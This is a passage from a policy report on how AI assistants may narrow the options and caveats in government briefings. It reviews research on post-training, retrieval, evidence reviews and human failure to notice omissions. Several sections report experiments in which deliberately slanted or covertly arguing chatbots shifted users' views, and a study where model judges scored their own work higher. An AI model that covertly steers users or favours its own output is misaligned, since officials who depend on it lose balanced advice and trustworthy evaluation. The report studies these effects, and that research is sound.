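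McSherry's objection matters for option lists. Suppose an official asks for ways to cut homelessness and the model includes a cap on rent increases. One tester might regard the cap as a relevant option and another as ideology nobody asked for. A supplier worried about losing a contract has a reason to train the model to leave the cap out. But the supplier could also decide that it is safest to include options from across the political spectrum. Comparing the model's lists before and after the supplier changed it to comply would show which approach the supplier took.

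The original order still applies, and the Defense Department has been adding detail. *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* (Harper, 2026) describes a memo of 20 October in which the department calls compliance mandatory and gives contracting staff template wording. According to an attachment to the memo, more information is generally available from sellers closer to the model's developer in the supply chain. A department that buys an assistant through a reseller may therefore learn less about why it behaves as it does.

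### One request, two lists

Suppose again that a housing minister asks how to cut homelessness. One official types "reduce rough sleeping cheaply" and another types "make housing affordable". Both are reasonable readings, since rough sleeping is the most visible kind of homelessness and high rents are one cause of homelessness. The assistant draws on the same twelve options as before, and the housing ministry supplies the documents. The supplier has used the system prompt to instruct the model to avoid contested proposals unless the user asks for them.

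| Layer | "Reduce rough sleeping cheaply" | "Make housing affordable" |
|---|---|---|
| The request suggests | Hostel places, eviction prevention, a rule against discharging people to the street, housing help for migrants | Social housing, office conversions, more state help with rent, a cap on rent increases |
| The department's documents | The discharge rule goes, because other ministries run prisons and hospitals | Help with rent goes, because the welfare ministry has the files |
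| The supplier's system prompt | Help for migrants goes, because it is contested | The rent cap goes, because it is contested |
| What remains | Hostel places and eviction prevention | Social housing and office conversions |

The officials' wording made the biggest difference, since the two lists had nothing in common even before the documents and the supplier's system prompt affected them. The word "cheaply" probably caused some of the difference by itself, because giving rough sleepers permanent homes with support would cost a lot at first. The documents then removed one option from each list, and so did the system prompt.

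If the government's contract requires the supplier to disclose its system prompt, an official could see any instruction to avoid contested proposals and ask for those proposals too. That could bring the rent cap and the help for migrants back into the briefing. But if the model learned to avoid contested proposals in post-training, reading the system prompt would not reveal it.

Neither briefing would look wrong to the minister, because each one's options fit the question in its first line. AlgorithmWatch supports existing advice, including that in the German government's guidelines, to try several prompts for the same task. Running both requests here would double the number of options and show the minister an earlier choice, between helping people already on the street and making homes cheaper for everyone.

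## What do models leave out when they list options or summarise a file?

Post-training can narrow the range of solutions a model proposes. In *Narrowing the Horizon*, Peter, Simperl and Devlin (2026) asked 29 language models thousands of times for the best way to deal with climate change and counted which solutions came up. They analysed only one-sentence answers, not briefings or lists of options, so applying the results to what ministers see takes some care.

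### The same question, 3,200 times

Peter and colleagues wrote 64 versions of one request by combining four adjectives, such as "best" and "most efficient", with four nouns, such as "action" and "pathway", and four goals, such as surviving climate change. Each model answered every version 50 times, with one sentence per answer. Models choose their words partly at random, so a single answer would not have shown how often a model mentions nuclear power.

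The researchers tested three models from each of eight families: a small base model, a post-trained model of similar size and a larger post-trained one. The base models were the baseline because they show what a model proposes before post-training. The researchers also tested ClimateGPT, which specialises in climate questions, and low-cost models from four leading developers, including Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5-Nano. They used another model to extract key terms from the 92,800 answers, then sorted the terms into 48 topics, partly by hand.

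The spread measures how varied the answers were. Each key term is turned into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and the spread is the average distance between every pair of terms. Suppose "solar power", "carbon tax" and "reforestation" are all 0.6 apart. A model that mentions each once has a spread of 0.6. A model that mentions solar power twice and a carbon tax once has a spread of 0.4, because the distance between the two mentions of solar power is zero.

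Base models gave the most varied answers. Post-training reduced this variety, and the larger post-trained models gave less varied answers than the small ones. After post-training, the models mentioned renewable energy far more often, and alternative economic systems, socio-political approaches and nuclear power less often.

The researchers repeated part of the test with poverty and homelessness, comparing the eight base models with large post-trained ones. The average spread was 0.71 for the base models and 0.59 for the post-trained ones. Universal basic income and job retraining came up more often in the post-trained models' answers, while landlord reform and pension reform came up less.

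### Forty-five times the odds

The rise of renewable energy is the study's most striking number. Between the small base models and the large post-trained ones, its log-odds ratio was 3.8. Peter and colleagues translate this as about 45 times more likely, since *e* to the power of 3.8 is about 45. But it is the odds that rose 45-fold, not the probability. The odds of something are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't:

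new odds = old odds × *e*^(log-odds ratio).

If a base model mentions renewable energy in 10% of its answers, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 45 gives 5 to 1, or a probability of about 83%, so mentions become about eight times as frequent, not 45 times. If the base model mentions renewable energy in 60% of its answers, the same odds ratio raises the figure to about 99%, which is less than twice as often.

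The table applies the same calculation to the topics where the researchers give a ratio between small base models and large post-trained ones. The 10% starting point is invented, and the real starting points differ between topics.

| Topic | Log-odds ratio | Odds multiplied by | Share of answers, if it started at 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renewable energy | 3.8 | 45 | 83% |
| Universal basic income | 3.3 | 27 | 75% |
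| Retraining for work | 2.4 | 11 | 55% |
| Landlord reform | −3.1 | 0.045 | 0.5% |
| Pension reform | −3.3 | 0.037 | 0.4% |

At 0.5%, a topic would appear about once in 200 answers. An official who asked a few times would almost certainly never see it.

Some of the missing variety was vague or extreme, and a good drafter would have dropped it too. Landlord reform included amending landlord laws, which governments do regularly, but also abolishing landlords altogether. Socio-political approaches included "systemic change" and "political will", whose cost no civil servant could estimate. One base model produced a call for "a social and environmental transformation at a societal level". Its post-trained version produced recommendations for renewable energy and carbon capture, which are much closer to something a minister can decide. Peter and colleagues accept that variety is not valuable for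 its own sake. Nuclear power is harder to dismiss as vague or extreme, since several governments already rely on it.

The ambiguity of the word "concrete" may also have affected the results. Every request asked for a "concrete" solution, and one post-trained model recommended a reinforced concrete structure. One of the 48 topics is materials, with key terms such as low-carbon concrete and fly ash. The ambiguity can't explain the rise of renewable energy, but it may have exaggerated a general shift towards infrastructure.

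### From one answer to a list of four

An official who asks for four options also gets the model's second, third and fourth choices. Suppose a model names social housing as the best way to cut homelessness in 70 answers out of 100, eviction prevention in 20, permanent homes with support in eight and a rent cap in two. These single answers suggest a strong bias towards building, but the model might list all four options if asked for four, and would probably leave out only the rent cap if asked for three. Results like those of Peter and colleagues therefore better indicate which options a short list would lose first than how much a long list would cover.

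The baseline is a bigger difficulty. Whether a briefing narrows the options depends on what people would have listed, and this comparison included no people. Peter and colleagues argue that base models are a cautious baseline because they have learned from only part of what humanity has written. That is reasonable if the worry is about public knowledge as a whole. But a base model that answers 3,200 times can draw on the ideas of many writers, including vegans, economists and people who want to end capitalism, while a civil servant drafting alone has only a few ideas. The post-trained model could be much narrower than the base model and still be broader than the civil servant.

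Besides post-training, the two groups of models also differ in prompt and size. Base models can only continue text, so their prompt began "If I had to describe" and ended "I would write the following:", which sounds more like an invitation to give a personal opinion. The table compares small base models with large post-trained ones, so its figures combine the effects of post-training and size. For climate change, the researchers also compared models of similar size and still found less spread after post-training, but they did not do this for homelessness.

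The test did not include retrieval, which a department would add. The researchers acknowledge that documents could change which topics appear, although they expect some of a model's tendencies to persist. The test also did not use the strongest models available, because sampling them so many times would have cost too much.

Some omissions differed between the models tested. Mentions of nuclear power became rarer after post-training in the eight model families, but were much more common in the four leading models, which also promoted carbon pricing more. On most other topics, the leading models matched the smaller models' pattern or took it further, including popular solutions in nearly every answer and unpopular ones in almost none. A department could not assume that the gaps it found in one model would also appear in the next one it bought.

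These results make it likely that if an official asks a model for a short list of options without supplying documents or asking for variety, the list will lean towards familiar, technical measures. They don't show that the official would have done better alone.

### Models against a web search

Wright, Masud and colleagues (2025), in *What and Whose Knowledge?*, used web search as their baseline, which is closer to what an official might otherwise do. They gave 27 models 200 different prompts on each of 155 topics, from nuclear weapons to the Berlin Wall. They then split the answers into 70 million claims and grouped those that meant the same thing. They did the same with up to 40 web pages per topic from a Google search.

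They measured variety with a formula that ecologists use to count species:

diversity = exp(−Σ *p* ln *p*),

where *p* is the share of all claims that belong to one group. The result is an effective number of claims. If a model makes four claims equally often, its diversity is 4. If one of the four accounts for 70% of what it writes and the others for 10% each, its diversity is only 2.6, because most readers will meet the same claim.

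GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621. The web pages averaged 3,110, or 18.7% more, and Wright and colleagues consider this difference a minimum. The gap is not enormous, and most model families had become more diverse with newer releases. A search widens an official's view only if the official reads the results, and few people open 40 pages before drafting a submission.

When the researchers used retrieval to give the models passages from web pages, average diversity rose from about 940 to about 1,600. The gain for each country's topics was closely related to how diverse the web pages about that country were. A department could therefore get a wider range of material by connecting an assistant to good documents, but it would probably gain much less from a store of its own old papers.

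Like Peter and colleagues, Wright and colleagues found that larger models gave less varied answers than smaller ones from the same period. They suggest that larger models memorise more, and so return to the same material when asked about the same topic. A department that pays for the largest model may therefore not get the widest range of ideas.

Language also affects what models leave out. The researchers asked about each country in English and compared the answers with Wikipedia. For five of the eight countries they checked this way, the answers matched the English pages significantly better than the local-language pages, and for none was the reverse true. An official looking abroad for homelessness policies could easily miss a scheme described mostly in the local language.

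The study measured factual claims, not options, so a model could give many different facts about housing and still suggest the same three policies. Its advantage is that a web search can reveal gaps that a comparison with base models would miss. Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025), in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*, argue that learning to predict text favours common ideas over rare ones. If so, models rarely suggest some options even before post-training begins.

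### Proposals from models and from researchers

People and models working on the same policy problem can each leave out things that the other includes. Ke, Zhou and Zhao (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Become Policy Refinement Partners?*, took ten articles from a Chinese journal on social security and removed the recommendations. They gave the rest of each article to OpenAI's GPT-4o and China's DeepSeek-R1 and asked each model for its own recommendations. Three experts then ranked the models' recommendations and the original ones without knowing which was which.

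DeepSeek-R1 came first on nine of the ten articles, and GPT-4o came last on nine. The experts commented that DeepSeek-R1's proposals were more innovative than the researchers', with more specific measures and clearer numerical targets, but weaker on costs, risks and practicality.

One article concerned social insurance for delivery riders. Ke and colleagues sorted the proposals from the human author and DeepSeek-R1 under ten headings, of which the human author covered six and DeepSeek-R1 nine. Only DeepSeek-R1's list included rewards for riders who kept up their contributions and sign-up points at delivery depots. It also included an idea from Germany, where people in very small jobs are exempt from contributions. Only the human author proposed a longer minimum contribution period for pensions and better medical insurance cover for outpatients.

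GPT-4o did worse on an article about families caring for disabled elderly people. The author wanted policy to treat the whole family as the unit that needs help, with different support at different stages. GPT-4o proposed larger subsidies, more community care and campaigns to promote respect for parents, but did not propose this change of approach. That omission matters more than a missing subsidy would, because it concerns how the problem is framed. Ke and colleagues picked these two articles to illustrate a win and a loss for the models, so they are not typical of the ten.

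The comparison may have favoured the models. Because models write in bullet points and researchers in paragraphs, Ke and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 condense the researchers' recommendations into bullet points before the experts saw them. Other experts checked that the meaning was unchanged, but condensing can still remove the reasoning that makes a proposal convincing. Journal authors also tend to add brief recommendations at the end of their research rather than survey all the options. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a model's list must be narrower than a person's.

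The weakness on costs and risks may be the more useful warning for briefings. A drafter could get ideas under nine headings from an assistant, but very little information about which ones the finance ministry would refuse to fund. The minister would then see many options without the information needed to choose well.

*What Would an LLM Do?* (Le Coz, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses decision scenarios across four cities to test whether models agree with experts, and with each other, about how to reduce homelessness. The scenarios come with policy choices already written, which makes answers easy to compare. However, this tests how a model chooses from a list, while the concern about briefings is mostly about who writes the list.

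The same is true of *Large Language Models as Data Sources*, a 2025 working paper in which researchers had GPT-4 score climate and sustainability policies on several measures of quality of life. The resulting ranking roughly agreed with one from an informed assessment exercise. A model can evidently give sensible scores to the options it is given, but that doesn't help with an option nobody has given it.

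Recommendations based on official reports are closer to a civil servant's work. In *Report-based Recommendations for Policy Making and Agency Operations* (2026), models acting as judges rated model-written recommendations as factually consistent with the original ones, but measures of shared wording gave low scores. Neither result shows what the models left out. A model that accurately reproduced only three of ten recommendations might still be consistent with the original, and low overlap could mean different recommendations or just different words. The models did better with a prompt written by subject experts. Two of the judges also gave higher scores to their own work, which is a reason not to let a model alone decide whether its list is good enough.

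### What goes missing in a summary

The most damaging omission in a summary is often a caveat. Suppose a report finds that paying councils to prevent evictions works well, but only where there are cheap homes nearby. If the summary leaves out that condition, the minister may choose the policy for a city where it will fail, even if the briefing lists every option.

*AI-Assisted vs human-only evidence review* (Egan, Leak-Smith and colleagues, 2025) describes a small British exercise that shows how this can happen. Two junior researchers separately reviewed the evidence on how new technology affects growth and productivity in Britain. One worked without AI, and the other used ChatGPT 4, Claude 2 and two AI tools for finding research papers. The work took place in early 2024, so the models were much weaker than today's.

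Claude once wrongly judged that a study did not cover Britain. The information that it did was only in a footnote. The researcher caught the mistake by checking the paper. Egan and colleagues found that Claude was generally more likely to go wrong when information was hard to find in the text. Caveats are often in hard-to-find places, such as footnotes, table notes and the limitations section near the end.

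The two researchers also found different evidence:

| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Studies on the long list | 77 | 35 |
| Studies in the final review | 20 | 22 |
| Final studies the other review lacked | 16 | 18 |
| Final studies published from 2018 onwards | 80% | 59% |
| Final studies focused on Britain | 20% | 50% |

Only four studies appeared in both reviews. The researcher with AI had started from a long list less than half as long, but readers of the finished papers could not have guessed this because the final numbers were nearly the same. It isn't obvious which review was better, since the one written without AI had newer studies and the one written with it had more about Britain, the country being studied. Two people working without AI might also have disagreed about what to include, and Egan and colleagues say they cannot separate the effect of the tools from differences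 between the researchers.

Each review identified six ways in which technology affects growth, and Egan and colleagues counted four of them as similar. One of the four was cost barriers. The review written without AI found that large firms can better absorb the high cost of new technology, while the other found that new technology can lower costs and make it easier for small firms to enter a market. A minister could draw quite different lessons from these findings, but counting themes would not reveal that either review had left anything out.

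As a last test, the team gave ChatGPT a 350-word briefing and asked it to go straight to its conclusions. ChatGPT suggested encouraging research and trade, improving skills, investing in digital infrastructure and supporting firms that adopt technology. The team found this sensible but "safe", and too general to act on. The researcher working without AI had made more specific suggestions, such as using networks of business owners to increase take-up of an existing government training scheme. A reader of ChatGPT's conclusions would find little to object to and would have no reason to think of the training scheme.

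### How much does a model miss?

Some of the best numbers on omission come from researchers' checks of their own tools. Before using a model to extract key terms from answers about climate change, Peter and colleagues compared two models with a person on 195 answers. GPT-5-mini found 94% of the terms the person had marked, and Llama 3.1, an older model, found 70%. The texts were very short and the task was simple, so a long file could well be harder.

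How much a model leaves out depends on its instructions as well as on the model. Wright and colleagues tried three prompts for splitting text into claims, three sentences at a time. With one prompt, the model missed an average of 0.06 relevant claims per passage. With another it missed 0.25, but its claims were of slightly higher quality. They chose the second because accuracy mattered more to them than completeness. That was sensible for their purpose, but an official summarising a file of objections might prefer the first, which would miss about six relevant claims in 300 sentences instead of about 25.

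Losses also build up when people summarise summaries, as in the papers that David Davis complained of. After three rounds, 83% of the important points survive if each round keeps 94% of them, but only 34% survive if each keeps 70%. These figures assume that every point is equally likely to disappear in each round. In practice, the main finding will probably survive all three, so the losses will fall more heavily on the caveats.

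Similar problems arise earlier, when someone decides which documents are worth reading. *Human, AI, or Both?* compared how two people, a person with AI, and AI alone screened 4,252 records for a literature review. It concluded that AI could reduce the workload, but that people still had to check even fully automated reviews for relevant articles excluded by mistake. A wrongly excluded article is harder to notice than a bad summary because the finished review doesn't mention it.

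### Who decides the themes?

Officials often need to know what a large pile of documents has in common, for instance after a public consultation. In *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026), Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle describe four ways of finding the themes in 63 United Nations documents about AI:

- Five experts read and labelled the documents by hand.
- A statistical program looked for words that tend to appear together, and produced 14 rough topics.
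- Analysts worked with a customised version of GPT-4 that followed a written procedure. It produced 713 labels, each with a quotation, from which the analysts built 12 themes.
- A script sent each document to a GPT model automatically. This produced 473 labels, also with quotations, and 57 overlapping themes, which the researchers reduced to nine.

All four methods found the same core subjects, including human rights, security and international cooperation. The experts also noticed implied relationships and unstated assumptions in the documents, while the models missed important context of this kind. In a briefing, an unstated assumption can matter more than anything the documents state. If every document in a file rests on the assumption that private landlords will house most homeless families, an accurate summary will repeat that assumption and the options will be based on it.

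A minority view is most at risk when someone merges the 57 themes into nine. The script read each document separately, so an objection raised in only three of them could still get its own label. But if someone then folded every theme found in fewer than five documents into a broader one, an objection from three small countries about the cost of regulation might become part of "international cooperation", which sounds like support.

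Turobov and Coyle set the rules for merging themes themselves, rather than leaving this to the model, and checked the nine themes left after merging against the labels and quotations. They argue that whoever writes these rules decides which themes exist, and that a better model would not change this. This seems right, although a model could propose the rules and a busy team might accept them without much thought.

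Turobov and Coyle want each analysis that uses a model to have a written procedure, and institutions to keep records of how they produced their evidence. If the labels and quotations were on file, someone who suspected that a view had been left out could look for it among the original 57 themes. The statistical program's 14 topics could not be checked this way, because the program supplied no quotations.

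## Do officials notice what is missing?

People usually don't notice when a list is incomplete, according to experiments that go back to the 1970s. Experts do better but still miss a lot. None of the experiments described here involved a minister reading a briefing with one option deliberately removed, so we have to use other people's results on other tasks to estimate how often officials would notice an omission.

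### A diagram with branches removed

A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. *Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) describes an experiment that used one for a car that won't start. Its branches included the battery, the fuel system, the ignition, vandalism and, last, "all other problems". The researchers asked people to divide 100 failures among the branches. Some people saw the whole tree, and others saw it with three branches removed.

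The failures from the missing branches should have moved to "all other problems". People who saw the whole tree put about 8 failures in 100 there. With three branches gone, the figure should have risen to about 47, but it rose only to 14. By this measure, people noticed about 15% of what the researchers had removed:

(14 − 8) ÷ (47 − 8) ≈ 0.15.

Experienced car mechanics did much better, but they still moved only about half as many failures as they should have.

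People may not have forgotten the causes missing from the fault tree. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, argued that people start by spreading the chances evenly over the categories they see, then adjust too little. Someone could know that vandals damage cars and still put too few failures under "other". A minister might likewise know that rent caps exist and still treat the four options in a briefing as the only ones. The fault tree at least had a branch reminding people that there were other causes, but few briefings have a heading for "all other options".

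### How many options do people think of?

A reader usually has to think of an option to notice that it is missing. *Research and Theory on Predecision Processes* (Gettys, 1983) summarised several years of experiments on how well people think of options. Gettys and three colleagues later published the main experiments in *An Evaluation of Human Act Generation Performance* (1987).

Students at the University of Oklahoma played student representatives on the parking committee and had unlimited time to list ways to ease a shortage of spaces on campus. The researchers combined everyone's ideas into one list, and other people rated them, with the best idea scoring 100. The typical student had 11 ideas, two or three of which scored above 45, while the combined list had 25 ideas above that score.

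| Idea | Rating | Students who thought of it |
|---|---|---|
| Improve the trolley and bus systems | 100 | 7% |
| Build a high-rise car park | 77.5 | 63% |
| Add spaces for small cars | 60 | 7% |
| Have staff park further away and take the trolley | 60 | 3% |
| Build car parks around the town, with a shuttle | 57.5 | 3% |

The student newspaper was writing about the high-rise car park at the time, which probably explains why so many students suggested it. At least 30% of the students thought of neither of the top two ideas. The best remaining idea scored 60, so their loss from omission was at least 40 points.

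Two or three good ideas might be enough for a short briefing, but the students' ideas usually weren't the best ones, and the students didn't know how many they had missed. In a second experiment, the typical student guessed that about three good ideas were missing, when over 20 were. Gettys compared this to a "silent" disease such as high blood pressure. Paying students up to a dollar for each good idea made almost no difference. A minister who believes that only a few options are missing has little reason to ask for more, even when much depends on the decision.

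Working in groups helped less than it could have. In a related task, students saw which classes someone was taking and listed what that person's main subject might be. Students working alone had a 34% chance of including the right answer. Four students talking together had a 43% chance, but combining the lists of four who had worked alone raised it to 54%. Discussion therefore lost more than half of what the three extra people could have added. A briefing in clearance has many readers, but they all start from the same draft, which makes them more like the group that talked.

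It isn't clear how much expertise helps. In *Ability and Expertise in Act Generation*, Engelmann and Gettys (1983) asked 12 psychology graduate students how their own department could keep attracting good students. They averaged 26 distinct ideas each, about twice as many as undergraduates had produced for the parking problem. Ten of the 12 suggested giving students more money, the idea that later got the top rating. But the graduate students also beat undergraduates on a problem where they had no special knowledge. They scored about twice as high on a test of divergent thinking, the ability to come up with many different answers, which may explain their success better than their knowledge does. Engelmann and Gettys also cite studies in which mechanics and curriculum advisers were nearly as bad as non-experts at listing possible explanations for a problem.

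### Decisions with only one option

Managers making real decisions often don't look for a second option. *Surprising but true* (Nutt, 1999) examined 356 decisions in American and Canadian organisations, about a quarter of them public agencies. Nutt interviewed the people involved and followed each decision for two years. Managers developed more than one option in under 20% of cases, and 70% of those decisions succeeded, compared with 56% of the rest.

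One of the cases shows how a description of the problem can hide an option. An Ohio agency had a growing backlog of appeals over social security benefits. Its director treated this as a processing problem and began handling similar claims together. The backlog kept growing until claims took a year. Then the director found the cause by chance, a loophole in the law that had accidentally made more people eligible, and the legislature closed it. A list of ten ways to process claims faster would have looked thorough but left out the option of changing the law.

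The 14-point difference in success doesn't prove that extra options cause better decisions. Managers with more time or support may both consider more options and find it easier to carry out whichever they choose. Nutt also measured success mainly by whether an organisation was still using the decision two years later, so a bad policy that lasted would count as a success. The 20% figure is more useful here. If most managers develop one option, an assistant that routinely produced four would often give them more to choose from, even if all four were ordinary.

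### When an automated aid misses something

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated tool instead of checking for oneself. Medaglia (2025), in *Better Policymaking in the Age of AI*, lists it among the risks of using AI to evaluate policies. People can follow a tool's bad advice, or they can fail to act because the tool didn't alert them, which is more like overlooking an option missing from a briefing.

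*Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) showed that people who have an automated aid can miss events it fails to report. Students watched instruments in a simulated cockpit and responded to certain events. Some had an aid that reported these events but occasionally missed one. When it did, only 59% of them responded, compared with 97% of students without it. Both groups could see the event on their instruments, so the students with the aid were probably watching less carefully.

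An official reading a briefing has a harder task than a pilot, because no instrument shows the missing option. But the official can put a draft aside and come back to it, while a pilot has to react at once.

*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) offers some reassurance about officials. The study gave 1,345 Dutch civil servants a prediction that conflicted with other evidence, and told some that it came from an algorithm and others that it came from a human expert. The civil servants were no more likely to follow the algorithm than the expert. Two earlier experiments outside the civil service had found the same. The civil servants may have been unusually wary, because the study took place soon after a scandal over the Dutch authorities' use of a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases. They also had the conflicting evidence in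 front of them, whereas a briefing that leaves out an option gives its reader no sign that anything is missing.

Officials sometimes produce worse work with an AI assistant than without one. *Assessing Generative AI value in a public sector context* (2025) describes an experiment at the Central Bank of Ireland in which people using generative AI scored 17% higher on a document task and finished it 34% faster. On a data task, they scored 12% lower and saved no significant time. At least some of them evidently accepted worse answers than they would have reached alone. Summarising a file is more like the document task, so the experiment gives no reason to expect every AI-assisted briefing to be worse, but it does suggest that checking by the user won't catch everything.

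### Writing with an assistant

The civil servant who drafts the briefing has the first and probably the best chance to notice what is missing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat et al., 2026) draws on interviews with 19 people about writing with an AI assistant and an analysis of how ideas developed in 1,291 writing sessions. Reading suggestions and deciding whether to accept them became a central part of the work. Writers often began doing this before they had fully worked out what they thought, then built on the ideas the assistant had suggested.

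The writers felt in full control because they could change any sentence, but that ability doesn't supply an idea they never had. A civil servant who starts with a blank page might remember a scheme from a previous job, but may never think of it if they start by judging four suggested options.

Some of the same researchers had earlier asked 1,506 people to write a short post about whether social media is good for society (Jakesch and colleagues, 2023, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*). Some participants had an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. Their posts leaned towards that side, and so did their answers to a later survey. Most did not notice that the assistant was slanted.

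Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*, studied 299 American Democrats and Republicans. In one task, which was closer to a minister's job, participants acted as a mayor and divided spare money among education, welfare, public safety and services for veterans. They then discussed it with a model that had a liberal slant, a conservative slant or no slant, and divided the money again. Those who had talked to a slanted model moved towards its position, even when it conflicted with their own party's.

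These experiments are good evidence that an assistant can influence people without their noticing. They are weaker evidence about whether people notice missing options, because every "mayor" could see all four services from the start. A more direct test would have left veterans' services off the list and counted how many participants asked about them.

An incomplete draft may also be hard to spot from its style. *LLM-generated messages can persuade humans on policy issues* (2025) reports three experiments with 4,829 people. Readers who found AI-written messages persuasive tended to think the author had used more facts, evidence and logic and had written dispassionately, while those who found human messages persuasive tended to see the author as unique and original. Civil servants learn to write briefings in a factual, dispassionate style, so an AI draft can sound right to an experienced reader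 even if its list of options is poor.

### A third option supplied by AI

An AI system can also lead people to choose something they hadn't considered. In *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins*, Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues (2025) recruited 192 Americans aged 18 to 28, each torn between two choices in their own lives. One was deciding between medical school and trading currencies full time. The control group thought the decision over on their own. The others talked to avatars of themselves 30 years older, with aged faces and cloned voices, who had supposedly lived with one of the choices.

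One group also met an avatar who had taken a third path, which a language model had devised from the participant's goals and values. A participant who loved teaching and was choosing between medicine and engineering might meet a professor of bioengineering. In this group, 20.0% ended up preferring the third option, while 2.7% of the control group ended up preferring something other than their original two options.

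That is eight people out of 40, compared with one out of 37. The researchers report a probability of 0.019 that a gap this large would arise by chance, which matches a test that looks for a difference in one direction only. Counting equally unlikely results in either direction gives about 0.03. Chance is still an unlikely explanation, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

The avatars may account for much of the effect. The system portrayed every path as turning out well, so participants heard a convincing older version of themselves argue for the third option, which is much more vivid than a line in a briefing would be. In the groups that met one avatar for one of their own options, 18.4% moved towards the first option and 15.4% towards the second, compared with 8.1% and 5.3% of controls. These differences were too small to rule out chance with much confidence.

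The experiment shows the effect of adding an option, but it didn't take away any choice that the control group would otherwise have had. The result still makes it plausible that a missing option can matter, since people rarely choose an option they have never heard of. To measure the effect of removal, researchers would have to start with a list that contains an attractive option, delete that option for half the participants and count how many of them suggest it themselves.

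### Eight weeks of covert argument

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the best evidence against the fear of hidden AI influence. In an experiment with 3,160 people, a chatbot covertly argued against users' views on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. After eight weeks, this had moved opinion by the equivalent of about 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points after a single conversation in which the chatbot openly tried to persuade people.

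This should reduce worries that officials who use a slanted assistant every day will gradually adopt its politics. It also fits Aldahoul and colleagues' experiment with voters, in which a model's ordinary lean had no detectable effect. A briefing may be closer to the open conversation, though, because it usually argues for a recommendation. The minister at least knows that the briefing is trying to persuade and can push back.

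A briefing can remove an option without changing anyone's opinion. Suppose a minister has no view on whether prisons should be allowed to discharge people to the street. If the briefing doesn't raise the question, the minister still has no view, and the government leaves the rule as it is. A survey of the minister's opinions before and after the briefing would show no influence.

A firm opinion also offers some protection against omissions. A minister who has campaigned for rent caps will notice if a paper on homelessness leaves them out. So removing an option is likely to have the most effect on readers who have never thought about it, while covert persuasion has to work on opinions that people already hold.

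### How experienced officials judge AI briefings

Several studies have asked experienced readers to rate AI-written policy documents. The earliest, Safaei and Longo's *The End of the Policy Analyst?*, compared briefing notes written by a model, written by people, and written by a model then edited by a person. Two panels of retired senior public servants judged the notes, and only one panel knew that the experiment involved AI. The model's unedited notes were not useful, though the panels' comments suggested that such notes might supplement an analyst's work.

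That result is now out of date. The model was an early one, and Safaei and Longo expected quality to improve considerably within a few years. By 2025, the experts in Ke and colleagues' comparison usually preferred DeepSeek-R1's recommendations to those of human researchers. Those experts saw competing lists side by side, which makes it much easier to notice what each one lacks, but a minister normally sees only one list.

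*Evaluating the efficacy and role of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policy making* (Breisinger, 2023) is the registered plan for a larger trial of whether being told that AI wrote a policy note affects how readers judge it. About 300 policymakers, analysts and others in 12 countries would each read a note, half of them one written by researchers and half one written by a chatbot. Some readers in each half would be told that AI had generated the content, whether or not it had. Readers would rate the note's credibility, balance, relevance, clarity and appearance, but not its completeness.

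The published results appear to come from this trial, but they concern research blogs rather than policy notes. *Man vs. machine* (Keenan, Karachiwalla and colleagues, 2026) found that readers in 11 countries rated AI-written blogs slightly lower than human ones, and that telling readers about the AI cancelled out the penalty. Both effects were statistically weak. Neither the real author nor the stated one affected whether readers said they would share the blog or look into the research. More than 350 people took part, including policymakers and academics, according to *Trust the messenger*, published by IFPRI, the food policy institute that ran the experiment. If experienced readers barely distinguish AI text from human text, a label saying AI helped write a briefing probably won't make them look much harder for what is missing.

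In *Investigating the productivity impact of Generative AI in the public sector*, Leigh and Wong (2024) planned a more direct test of civil servants' work. Each of 10 to 20 Australian public servants would do four half-hour tasks, two with AI and two without, and senior public servants would mark the answers. The trial's registry entry lists no results. With so few participants, the trial could have detected only a large difference.

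*Key insights*, from the Australian government's trial of Copilot, reports that about 65% of the managers surveyed saw a benefit to their teams' quality and efficiency, particularly in producing briefing materials quickly. These are managers' opinions, and they are weak evidence about omissions. A manager would probably think just as well of a briefing that left out the best option, if nothing showed that it was missing.

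### From students to ministers

Officials share many of the weaknesses in judgment that psychologists find in students. *Biased Policy Professionals* (Banuri, Dercon and Gauri, 2019) reports experiments with staff of the World Bank and Britain's aid ministry. The staff's choices depended on whether the researchers described the same outcomes as gains or losses, and their political leanings affected how they read evidence. *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer and colleagues, 2018) reports that elected politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel were more inclined than ordinary citizens to stick with a failing course and to prefer whatever the researchers called the status quo.

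None of this shows that officials miss omissions as often as students do. A permanent secretary with 20 years in housing has seen dozens of schemes and should do at least as well as the mechanics did with the fault tree. A minister who moved to housing from transport last month may do no better than a student. Ministers also have people to help them, and in a further experiment by Banuri et al., discussion with colleagues appeared to reduce some of the biases.

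The number of readers makes a large difference if they think independently. Suppose each has a 7% chance of thinking of the missing option, as the students had with the best parking idea. The chance that at least one of *n* readers thinks of it is

1 − (1 − 0.07)^*n*.

With ten readers, the chance that at least one thinks of the idea is about 52%. For an idea as familiar as the high-rise car park, which 63% of students thought of, two readers give an 86% chance. The real chances will be lower, because everyone in clearance reads the same four options first, and anyone who thinks of a fifth still has to decide it's worth a comment.

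Reviewers are therefore most likely to restore options that are already well known. In the homelessness example, there is a good chance they would restore a rent cap, because newspapers write about rent caps and campaigners lobby for them. They are much less likely to restore a rule against discharging people to the street, because few people in a housing ministry would think of it.

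## Could assistants widen the options instead?

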